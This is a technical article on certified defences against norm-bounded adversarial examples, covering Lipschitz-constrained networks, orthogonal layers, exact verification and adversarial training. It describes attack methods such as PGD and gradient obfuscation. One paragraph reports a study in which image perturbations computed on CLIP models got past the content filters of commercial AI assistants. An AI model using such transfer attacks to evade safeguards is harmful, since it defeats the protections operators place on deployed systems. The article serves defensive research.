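# Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing: guarantees against norm-bounded adversarial examples

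## Adversarial examples and what a certificate promises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing are two ways of building a classifier that computes a distance along with its answer for each image. A mathematical proof guarantees that no change smaller than that distance can alter the answer. Lipschitz-bounded networks get this guarantee by capping how much the network can amplify any change to its input, and randomized smoothing gets it by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Researchers developed both methods mainly for image classifiers in the second half of the 2010s, when defences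 without proofs kept failing.

### Small changes, wrong answers

A computer stores a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An image classifier is a function F that takes such a list x and returns one score for each class, so a network that reads handwritten digits returns ten scores. The predicted class f(x) is the one with the highest score. The scores usually change smoothly as the pixels change, but the predicted class changes abruptly when another class's score becomes the highest. An attacker tries to make this happen while changing the pixels as little as possible.

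The study of such inputs began as a security question, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious by counting keywords. They assumed an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass, knows some or all of the classifier, and can alter the file only up to a maximum distance. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker can only add keywords. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest. With 5 to 10 added keywords, it got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. An attacker who did not know the trained model did nearly as well by using a stand-in built from 100 files.

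Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same weakness in image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine. For every network they studied, the routine found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

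Random noise is far less harmful than changes chosen by an adversary. One of their digit networks classified all its training images correctly after the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but misclassified every one after deliberately chosen changes that averaged 0.058. You can therefore learn almost nothing about how a model will fare against an adversary by testing it on noisy images.

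The changes also carried over from one network to another, even to networks trained on different images, and attackers still exploit this. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed small image changes on public CLIP models (networks that relate pictures to text), without needing a new attack algorithm. They then showed the altered pictures to commercial assistants whose internals they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify a person or accept a picture that their filters should have blocked.

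### Norms, balls and threat models

"Slightly" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it, and most of the field defines it with a norm, a measure of the size of a change. Write δ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Two norms matter most:

- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values in the image.
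- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The inputs within distance r of x form a norm ball of radius r. In d dimensions, this is a round ball under l2 and a cube under l-infinity. A common l-infinity radius in benchmarks is 8/255, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

The l2 norm is harder to picture, because an attacker can concentrate a change of a given size in a few pixels or spread it over many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that a change with l2 norm 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 grey levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it would alter each value by about two thirds of a grey level. A person would recognise the picture in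 all of these cases.

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can change and, usually, what the attacker knows. In the norm-bounded threat model, the attacker may pick any point in the ball around the input, but only those points. Most work on defences also assumes the "white-box" setting, in which the attacker has full access to the network and its weights. Critics have reasonably questioned whether real attackers stay within a ball, but the ball is precise enough for a proof.

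### Why testing against known attacks kept failing

The early defences had no proofs. A team would propose one, run the known attacks against it, and report that most of them no longer worked. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one step:

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α·g)

Here g is the direction that raises the network's error fastest, α is the step size, and Proj moves the point back into the ball if the step has left it. After a few hundred steps, the attacker checks whether the label has changed.

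PGD needs a usable gradient, so a defence can look strong just because it spoils the gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that came without proofs, and found that seven looked strong for this reason. Some included a step with no derivative, some transformed the image at random, and some ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adversarial examples still existed in the ball, but PGD failed to find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that spoiled the gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

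Better testing did not fix the problem. By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence was trying adaptive attacks on it, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen recent defences from top conferences, using well-known tools. Often the original team had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In other cases the attack maximized a poor proxy for misclassification, so even perfect optimization would have missed adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

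This record has a logical cause as well as a human one. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. Failed attacks cannot show this, however many there are.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof, computed for one input x, that the prediction stays the same throughout a norm ball:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

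The number r is the certified radius. No attack method appears anywhere in the statement. It covers PGD, every refinement of PGD, and attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay inside the ball. (With randomized smoothing the statement holds except for a small probability of error, which the operator chooses in advance.)

A certificate is comparable to memory safety in a programming language. A program written in C can write past the end of a block of memory, and attackers have exploited such bugs for decades while programmers patched them one at a time. A memory-safe language such as Java uses its compiler and run-time checks to rule out that kind of bug altogether. Similarly, a certificate excludes a family of attacks rather than a single attack, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) put it in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*.

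A certificate is narrower than Java's protection, which covers the whole program on any input. It applies to a single input, out to a given radius, and the next image has its own radius, which may be close to zero. Better engineering can't remove this limit, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has a decision boundary, and a tiny perturbation can change its answer on an input right beside that boundary.

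Because certificates come one input at a time, researchers summarize them over a test set:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.
- Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate of at least r.
- Empirical robustness is the share that it still labels correctly under the attacks someone has actually run.

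The share of inputs that are truly safe at a given radius lies between certified accuracy and empirical robustness. For a fixed model, this gap narrows when a better proof raises certified accuracy or a better attack lowers empirical robustness. One classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had a clean accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 37% at an l2 radius of 1.0. The 20-point difference consists of images that the classifier labelled correctly but that were not certified at that radius. Some of them may still be safe there, but the certificates don't show which ones.

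### Robust, provably robust, and correct

People often confuse these three properties, but a model can easily have some of them without the others. A model is robust at an input if no change within the ball alters its answer. It is provably robust there if someone can also prove this by computation. Brau and colleagues give two examples of the difference. A network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool and yet offer no way to prove it. A linear classifier has a simple formula for the distance from any input to its decision boundary, so certificates are trivial to compute, but they guarantee little if that distance is tiny.

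A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class. It has a certificate for every image, yet on a test set with ten equally common classes it would be right a tenth of the time.

A system may also certify a large radius for the wrong label when an attacker has already altered the image, for example by pushing a picture of a cat well into the region that the classifier labels "dog". The certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but it doesn't show whether the image was altered. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because it is measured on a test set with true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have.

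A certificate is still useful when the origin of an image is unknown. Suppose the image has a certified radius of 0.5, and the operator has reason to believe that nobody could have altered it by more than that. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same label. That label may be wrong, but it would have been wrong without the attack too. This conclusion depends on the operator's assumption about the attacker, which no computation on the network can establish.

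### Exact verification and adversarial training

A more direct way to get a proof is to take an ordinary trained network and check the entire ball. Most image networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once each ReLU is fixed to one of these two cases, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases to check, or about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

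Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, a solver that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They used it on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved several properties, including that small changes to certain inputs leave the advice to the aircraft unchanged. They also argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method can grow explosively in the worst case. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for a network with one layer and a single output.

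Good solvers do well on many real networks despite the worst-case hardness, and they have improved a great deal. The 2026 benchmarks in the field's yearly contest included image networks far larger than the aircraft ones. Yet the organizers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still describe neural network verification as "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Their rules allow six hours for a whole benchmark, which might mean 100 questions at 3.6 minutes each, and one question can concern a single image at a single radius. Exact verification also does not make a network more robust; if the network is fragile, the solver just returns a counterexample.

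Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing avoid the hardness of exact verification by being conservative. Given enough time, an exact method always determines whether the ball contains an adversarial example. A conservative method may leave a ball uncertified even when it contains none, but the computation stays manageable on large networks.

Adversarial training gives up on proof. During training, a procedure such as PGD attacks each image inside the ball, and the network learns from the altered version. In symbols, the aim is to choose the weights θ that minimize the average over the training data of

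max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ)

where y is the true label and ε is the radius. PGD only approximates the maximum. When it misses the worst change in the ball, the network trains against something milder than the real worst case, and nobody can tell by how much.

Adversarial training has outlasted nearly all its rivals. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the defences of 2018, its claims held up best, with 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) at an l-infinity radius of about 8/255. Some later models have done better. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten from a public leaderboard that score between 43.21% and 70.69% at that radius. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27% to 64% for another selection of models under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with clean accuracies of 82% to 94%. These figures all measure empirical robustness, so a stronger attack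 could lower them. Eight years without a collapse is decent evidence that the gains are real, but the defences that failed were once supported by the same kind of evidence.

Brau and colleagues compare the four approaches by whether they make a model more robust and whether they certify it. The cost of each answer separates them further:

| Approach | Makes the model more robust | Proves it for a given input | Work for each input |
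|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | No | One pass through the network |
| Exact verification | No | Yes, or finds a counterexample | A search that can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs |
| Randomized smoothing | Yes | Yes, with a small chosen probability of error | Many passes, on noisy copies |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | Yes | Yes | One pass through the network |

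## How a bound on amplification becomes a certificate

A Lipschitz-bounded network's certificate depends on its margin and a bound on how fast its scores can change with the input. The margin is the top class's score minus the runner-up's, both read from the network's output. The bound limits how fast the margin can shrink. If the margin is 0.5 and can shrink by at most L per unit of input distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.5/L can change the predicted class.

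### From amplification to a radius

As before, F(x) is the list of scores for an image x. F is L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖₂

The smallest L that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant of F, the largest factor by which F can enlarge the distance between two inputs. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, who stated a condition of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series. The condition applies only to the scores, because the predicted class jumps at the decision boundary.

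Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) turned the inequality into a certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Let c be the predicted class and j any other class. An attacker adds δ to the image, which changes the score of c by a and the score of j by b.

1. Both a and b are entries in the list F(x + δ) − F(x), so √(a² + b²) is at most the length of the whole list, which is at most L‖δ‖.
2. The gap between the two scores changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), it changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖.
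3. The gap starts at F_c(x) − F_j(x), so it stays above zero as long as √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than that.
4. The runner-up has the smallest gap. If it cannot overtake c, no other class can.

The certified radius is therefore

r = margin / (√2·L)

At exactly this distance the two scores could tie, so strictly speaking the guarantee covers every smaller change.

Suppose L = 1 and the network scores a picture 1.9 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.2 for "truck". The margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. At worst, a change of that length lowers "cat" by 0.25 and raises "dog" by 0.25, so both score 1.65. Researchers usually test l2 certificates on small colour images at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This certificate covers the first two but not the third, which would require a margin of about 0.6.

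The factor √2 is specific to the l2 norm. In Brau and colleagues' general formula, the divisor for l-infinity is 2L, because under that norm both scores can move by the full amount at once. Bounding the difference F_c − F_j directly also avoids the √2. If the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum, with weights w_c and w_j, the difference changes at a rate of at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

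A large margin doesn't certify robustness unless L is also known. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing every score by the same number shrinks the margin and L by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change.

### Why an ordinary network gains nothing

Almost any standard network is Lipschitz (networks with attention layers are the main exception), so the theorem applies to it, but L is hard to find. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, studied approximation for the l-infinity norm and the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. They showed that, under a standard conjecture, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer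 even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

An upper bound on L is still easy to compute, and Szegedy and colleagues already used one in their 2013 paper. If one layer enlarges distances at most threefold and the next at most twofold, the two together enlarge them at most sixfold. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the factor is the spectral norm of W, the most that W can stretch any vector. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its factor is 1. The product of all the factors is an upper bound on L for the whole network.

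This product grows quickly with depth. Ten layers, each with constant 2, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 10/(1.414 × 1,024), about 0.007. The product can be far larger in real networks. Scaman and Virmaux got about 36 million for AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only about 0.0000002.

Much of this is slack in the bound. Scaman and Virmaux also trained a ten-layer network on inputs with just two coordinates, few enough for them to search a grid for the steepest point. They found a slope of about 17, while the product of the layers' constants was 19,248. Each layer stretches some directions much more than others. The product is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most lines up, after the ReLUs, with the direction the next layer stretches most, and in practice they tend not to. Some of the slack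 comes from using constants that are larger than necessary. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the sigmoid, an older alternative to ReLU, has a constant of 1/4, where Scaman and Virmaux had used 1.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, give the example of |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which has constant 1 in l-infinity, and the second adds the two ReLU outputs, which has constant 2. The product of these constants is 2, twice the true value, because it counts both ReLUs as active when at most one is for any x. Huster and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of ReLU layers brings the l-infinity product for |x| below 2. A ReLU network that has to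 keep this product at 1 therefore cannot represent |x|, which is one reason designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks often replace the ReLU.

Even knowing L exactly would not give an ordinary network a useful certificate, because small changes to the input really can change its output sharply. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56, a network with 56 layers, had a margin of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of just 0.34, one thirtieth as large, but its certified radius was about 0.24, more than three times that distance. For its margin to vanish so quickly, the ResNet must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100, and no correct certificate for it on this picture could exceed about 0.07.

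The ResNet's answer changes at a distance of 0.07, whereas 0.24 is a proven minimum for the 1-Lipschitz network, whose true boundary may lie farther out. Both distances come from a single picture chosen as an illustration, but they show why the network has to be built and trained for the certificate from the start.

### Global and local bounds

A global Lipschitz constant limits the slope between any two inputs, including random static that nobody will submit. A certificate for x only needs a limit on the slope inside the ball around x. The smallest such limit is a local Lipschitz constant, which is never larger than the global constant and can be much smaller.

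Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, built their certificates on local bounds. They choose a ball of radius R around the image, bound the slope of F_c − F_j inside it, and divide the gap by that slope. The bound is only valid inside the ball, so the certified radius is the quotient or R, whichever is smaller. Suppose the gap is 0.5:

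- With R = 0.2 and a slope of at most 1, the quotient is 0.5, but the certificate stops at 0.2.
- With R = 0.4 and a slope of at most 1.25, the quotient and the certificate are both 0.4.
- With R = 1 and a slope of at most 5, the certificate is 0.1.

The best choice here is R = 0.4.

Hein and Andriushchenko also argued against global bounds. An ideal classifier, they wrote, is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply between classes, so the sharp transitions determine the global constant and shrink the certificates even for images far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

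Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, replied that a classifier doesn't need this shape. If local bounds certify a finite set of images at radius ε, any two with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their ε-balls would share a point with two labels. A boundary can therefore be drawn midway between the classes, and a new score defined that rises steadily with distance from it. This score has the same slope everywhere, so its global constant certifies the same images. The proof shows that such a function exists, but not that training will find it or that it will do well on new images.

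The global approach has done better than its critics expected. At a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues beat the certified accuracy of the best earlier deterministic method, which used local bounds, by about 7 percentage points. Local bounds also take a lot of computation, because they have to be recomputed for every image. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes one accurate technique as intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs unless the network is first simplified around the image.

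Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much radius each simplification costs. They compared an ordinary network with one they had trained to keep its Lipschitz bound small relative to its margins. Each figure is the factor by which the step shortens the radius:

| Simplification | Ordinary network | Trained for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound in place of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
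| Global constant in place of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant in place of the smallest successful attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

These ratios are rough because the true constants could only be estimated from the steepest gradients found. Still, nearly all of the ordinary network's loss came from the product bound. Its median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack needed a change of 0.97. Training raised the median certified radius to 1.02.

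When Leino and colleagues searched their own networks, the average local slope they found was only 6% to 35% of the global bound, so a good local bound might still certify more images. A tighter global bound could also help. On CIFAR-10, the steepest slope they found anywhere was about 70% of the global bound, and if that slope were the true constant, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64%.

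### When the radius equals the true distance

With two classes, one can follow a single score g = F₁ − F₂, which is zero on the decision boundary. Suppose g is 1-Lipschitz, and let z be the boundary point nearest to x. Then

|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖

so |g(x)| is a certified radius and never exceeds the true distance. The two are equal when g changes at a slope of exactly 1 all the way from z to x. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers, whose certificate equals the size of the smallest successful attack. Linear classifiers also get an exact answer, as Hein and Andriushchenko showed, if one bounds the difference between each pair of scores directly.

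The certificate understates the distance to the boundary when the slope between the boundary and x is lower than the global Lipschitz constant. Suppose g rises at a slope of 1/2 over the two units between the boundary and x, and reaches a slope of 1 elsewhere. The global constant is 1 and g(x) = 1, so the certified radius is 1, although the boundary is 2 away. With more than two classes, the factor of √2 reduces the radius further unless the top score can fall and the runner-up rise equally fast, each at a rate of L/√2.

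### What the proof establishes and what it assumes

The proof covers every possible change within the certified radius. The operator computes L once, after training. Certifying each new image then requires only one forward pass to get its ordinary scores, a subtraction and a division. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set, 10,000 images, in under half a second.

The certificate requires a number that is at least as large as the true L. Since L is in the denominator, an underestimate makes the radius too large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) estimates local constants with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, but Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that such an approximation cannot certify anything. Power iteration, the usual routine for computing spectral norms, is a subtler case. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives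 an underestimate. If the estimated norm of each of ten layers is 1% too low, the product is about 10% too low, and a reported radius of 0.354 should be 0.32.

The proof also treats every weight and score as an exact real number, but computers round them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that wrongly computed constants and rounding errors had each led a published certifier to issue false certificates.

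## Building and training networks that cannot amplify a change

Designers build most Lipschitz-bounded networks from layers that never increase a distance, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by 1. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because rescaling the scores leaves the certified radii unchanged. The hard part is keeping the network expressive under this limit and then training it to have large margins.

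### Why orthogonal weights make the bound tight

The product bound is loose for ordinary networks because each layer stretches some directions more than others. The singular values of a matrix measure this stretching. The matrix turns the sphere of vectors of length 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The largest singular value is the spectral norm.

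An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Therefore ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖² for every x, and all the singular values of W are 1. Since W scales every direction equally, it doesn't matter how the directions of successive layers line up. For ten orthogonal matrices in a row, the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1.

Spectral normalization takes less computation to cap a layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. It divides the weight matrix W by its largest singular value, which may leave the other singular values far below 1. If a signal loses half its length at each layer, about a thousandth of it remains after ten layers. The certificate is still valid, but the scores barely change with the image and the margins are tiny.

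Designers lose little by requiring weight matrices to be orthogonal, meaning that their singular values all equal 1. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) considered networks that return a single score, have weight matrices of norm at most 1, and have a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. They proved that one can replace every weight matrix in such a network with an orthogonal one without changing the function. Designers want a slope of 1 because the certified radius then equals the true distance to the boundary.

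A matrix that is not square can only be partly orthogonal. It can preserve every length when it turns 64 numbers into 128, but it has to discard some directions when it turns 128 into 64. Even then, it never increases the distance between two inputs, so the certificate still holds.

### A penalty in the loss

The oldest of the three ways to impose the constraint is to punish violations during training. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add this term to the training loss for each weight matrix:

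(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1.

Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on this penalty, with β and the step size both ½, is the same as an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix:

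W ← W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

Each step turns a singular value σ of W into σ(3 − σ²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values are 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Convergence is quick, but training changes W after every batch of images, and minimizing the classification loss doesn't keep W orthogonal. Running the algorithm to the end after every batch takes too much computation, so Parseval training runs only a few steps each time, which leaves W close to orthogonal.

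A certificate requires a specific number, so if training keeps each layer's norm only close to 1, the operator has to compute the norms of the trained layers and divide the margin by their product.

Anil and colleagues built the same algorithm into the network's layers. Each layer applies two or three iterations to its stored parameters on every pass during training, and 15 or more at the end, when precision matters. The classification loss is then computed with weights that are already nearly orthogonal, so it does not have to be traded off against a penalty.

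### Formulas that turn free parameters into valid weights

In most later designs, the optimizer adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into weights that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Ordinary gradient descent works because it updates only θ. In most of these designs, the operator can compute the weights once after training and store them.

In the table, A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), and D is the diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

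| Layer | Formula | Orthogonal? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Yes | Inverts a full-size matrix |
| SOC (skew-orthogonal convolution) | W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Only with all the terms | Extra convolutions for every image |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | W = θD^(−1/2) | Not in general | Shrinks some directions |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹·ReLU(θᵀx + b) | Not a matrix | Shrinks some directions |
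| BRO (block reflector) | W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Yes | One layer reaches only symmetric matrices |

The Cayley transform is easiest to see in two dimensions. Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between the rows, take A = [0 −1; 1 0]. Then:

1. I − A = [1 1; −1 1].
2. I + A = [1 −1; 1 1], and its inverse is ½·[1 1; −1 1].
3. The product of the first matrix and this inverse is W = [0 1; −1 0].

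W rotates the point (3, 4) a quarter turn clockwise to (4, −3), keeping its length at 5. If the entries of A are −a and a instead of −1 and 1, the angle is 2·arctan(a), so no finite a gives a half turn. The formula works for every skew-symmetric A, because I + A always has an inverse. For a wide layer, the slow step is computing that inverse repeatedly during training.

SOC uses the matrix exponential, the infinite sum in the table. For the same A, it gives a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees. A computer can add only finitely many terms, and the truncated sum is not quite orthogonal. Stopping after A²/2 sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), which has length 1.118, so this layer would enlarge some distances by about 12%. More terms shrink the error, but each requires another convolution for every image the network classifies. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers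 and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found SOC layers could have a Lipschitz constant above 1 for this reason.

AOL gives up exact orthogonality to avoid both the inverse and the infinite sum. It shrinks each column of θ according to how much that column overlaps with all the others. This guarantees a norm of at most 1, but usually shrinks the columns more than necessary. For θ = [1 1; 0 1], W has singular values of 1 and 0.41. If the columns of θ are already perpendicular, AOL only rescales them to length 1, so W is exactly orthogonal. Training tends to make the layers nearly orthogonal.

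SLL builds the activation into the layer and combines the result with the layer's input through a residual connection. Ordinary residual connections weaken certificates because if F has constant 1, x + F(x) can have constant 2, so the product bound can double with every layer. SLL avoids this by subtracting instead of adding, and by using the same matrix θ before and after the ReLU. Each layer is then a small step downhill on a convex, bowl-shaped function. Two points that both take such a step never move farther apart, provided the step isn't too long, and D sets its length.

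The idea behind SLL comes from LipSDP, a method that bounds a whole network at once. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes how LipSDP solves an optimization problem that accounts for how steep each activation can be. This gives much tighter bounds than the product of norms, but the computation in the paper's training scheme grows with the cube of the number of activations. SLL avoids solving the large problem by using a formula to satisfy a condition of this type one layer at a time.

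The BRO layer in Lai and colleagues' BRONet is a reflection. It reverses the part of its input x that lies in the span of θ's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. With the single column θ = (1, 1), it sends (3, 4) to (−4, −3). Its matrix is W = I − 2P, where P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. Since W is symmetric and P² = P, we have WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I, so W is orthogonal.

The matrix to invert has only as many rows as θ has columns, and the formula is exact and needs no iterations. But if θ is square, W is −I, so θ must have fewer columns than rows. A single block reflector can't produce the quarter turn from the Cayley example, because its matrix is always symmetric. Two reflections in a row can, so depth makes up for some of this limitation.

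Making a layer exactly orthogonal has practical value because approximate methods can fail. An earlier orthogonal layer called LOT uses Newton's method to find a matrix square root, and Lai and colleagues found that it failed to become orthogonal when training started from a standard random initialization, even with 64-bit numbers. LOT also uses more memory. When they swapped different layers into one architecture, they could fit two LOT layers, six Cayley layers or twelve BRO layers. Yet the seven kinds of layer they compared were within two percentage points of one another in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. The choice of formula seems to affect the computing resources needed more than it affects robustness.

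### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. A convolution is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix, but that matrix is too large to invert at every training step. For a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels (numbers per pixel), it has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or over four billion entries.

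Making the kernel orthogonal doesn't ensure that the convolution preserves the size of its input. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. When it slides along a row of pixels that are all 1, every output is 1.4, an increase of 40%. When the pixels alternate between 1 and −1, the outputs are only 0.2 in size, a decrease of 80%.

The two signals in this example are the slowest and the fastest possible waves, and the solution is to handle each wave separately. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the edges of the image never mixes these frequencies. It multiplies each wave by a small matrix with one row and one column per channel, so the 65,536-wide problem splits into 1,024 separate problems of size 64 by 64. A designer can apply the Cayley or BRO formula to each small matrix and transform back. The Fourier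 transform preserves length (up to a fixed scale), so the whole convolution is orthogonal.

The resulting kernel generally covers the whole image, so it takes less computation to apply the layer in the frequency domain. This requires one Fourier transform and one inverse transform per layer, including at test time, and the arithmetic uses complex numbers, which current hardware handles poorly at low precision. The convolution also wraps around, mixing the left edge of the image with the right edge. BRONet reduces this mixing by padding the image with zeros before the convolution and cropping the border afterward. Cropping slightly reduces the norm of the output but cannot increase the distance between two outputs.

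Other designs build the kernel from small orthogonal pieces, without the Fourier transform. *Orthogonium* (2026) is a software library of such layers for fully connected and convolutional networks.

### Activations that keep the gradient

Orthogonal weights cannot keep a network's slope at 1 if the activation between them shortens vectors, as ReLU can. The slope of a score is the length of its gradient, which is computed by passing a vector backwards through the layers. With capped weights, each layer can only preserve or shrink that vector's length. A ReLU sets the vector's entry to zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative. To keep a slope of 1 at every input, every ReLU that affects the score must therefore stay active. An active ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the network is then linear.

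Anil and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a network's weights have norm at most 1, and each activation acts on one number at a time, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. If the network's slope is 1 almost everywhere, then it computes a linear function. The result covers ReLU, the sigmoid and most other common activations. They also saw the conflict in training. As they tightened the Lipschitz constraint, more ReLUs stayed active and the networks became less able to represent nonlinear functions.

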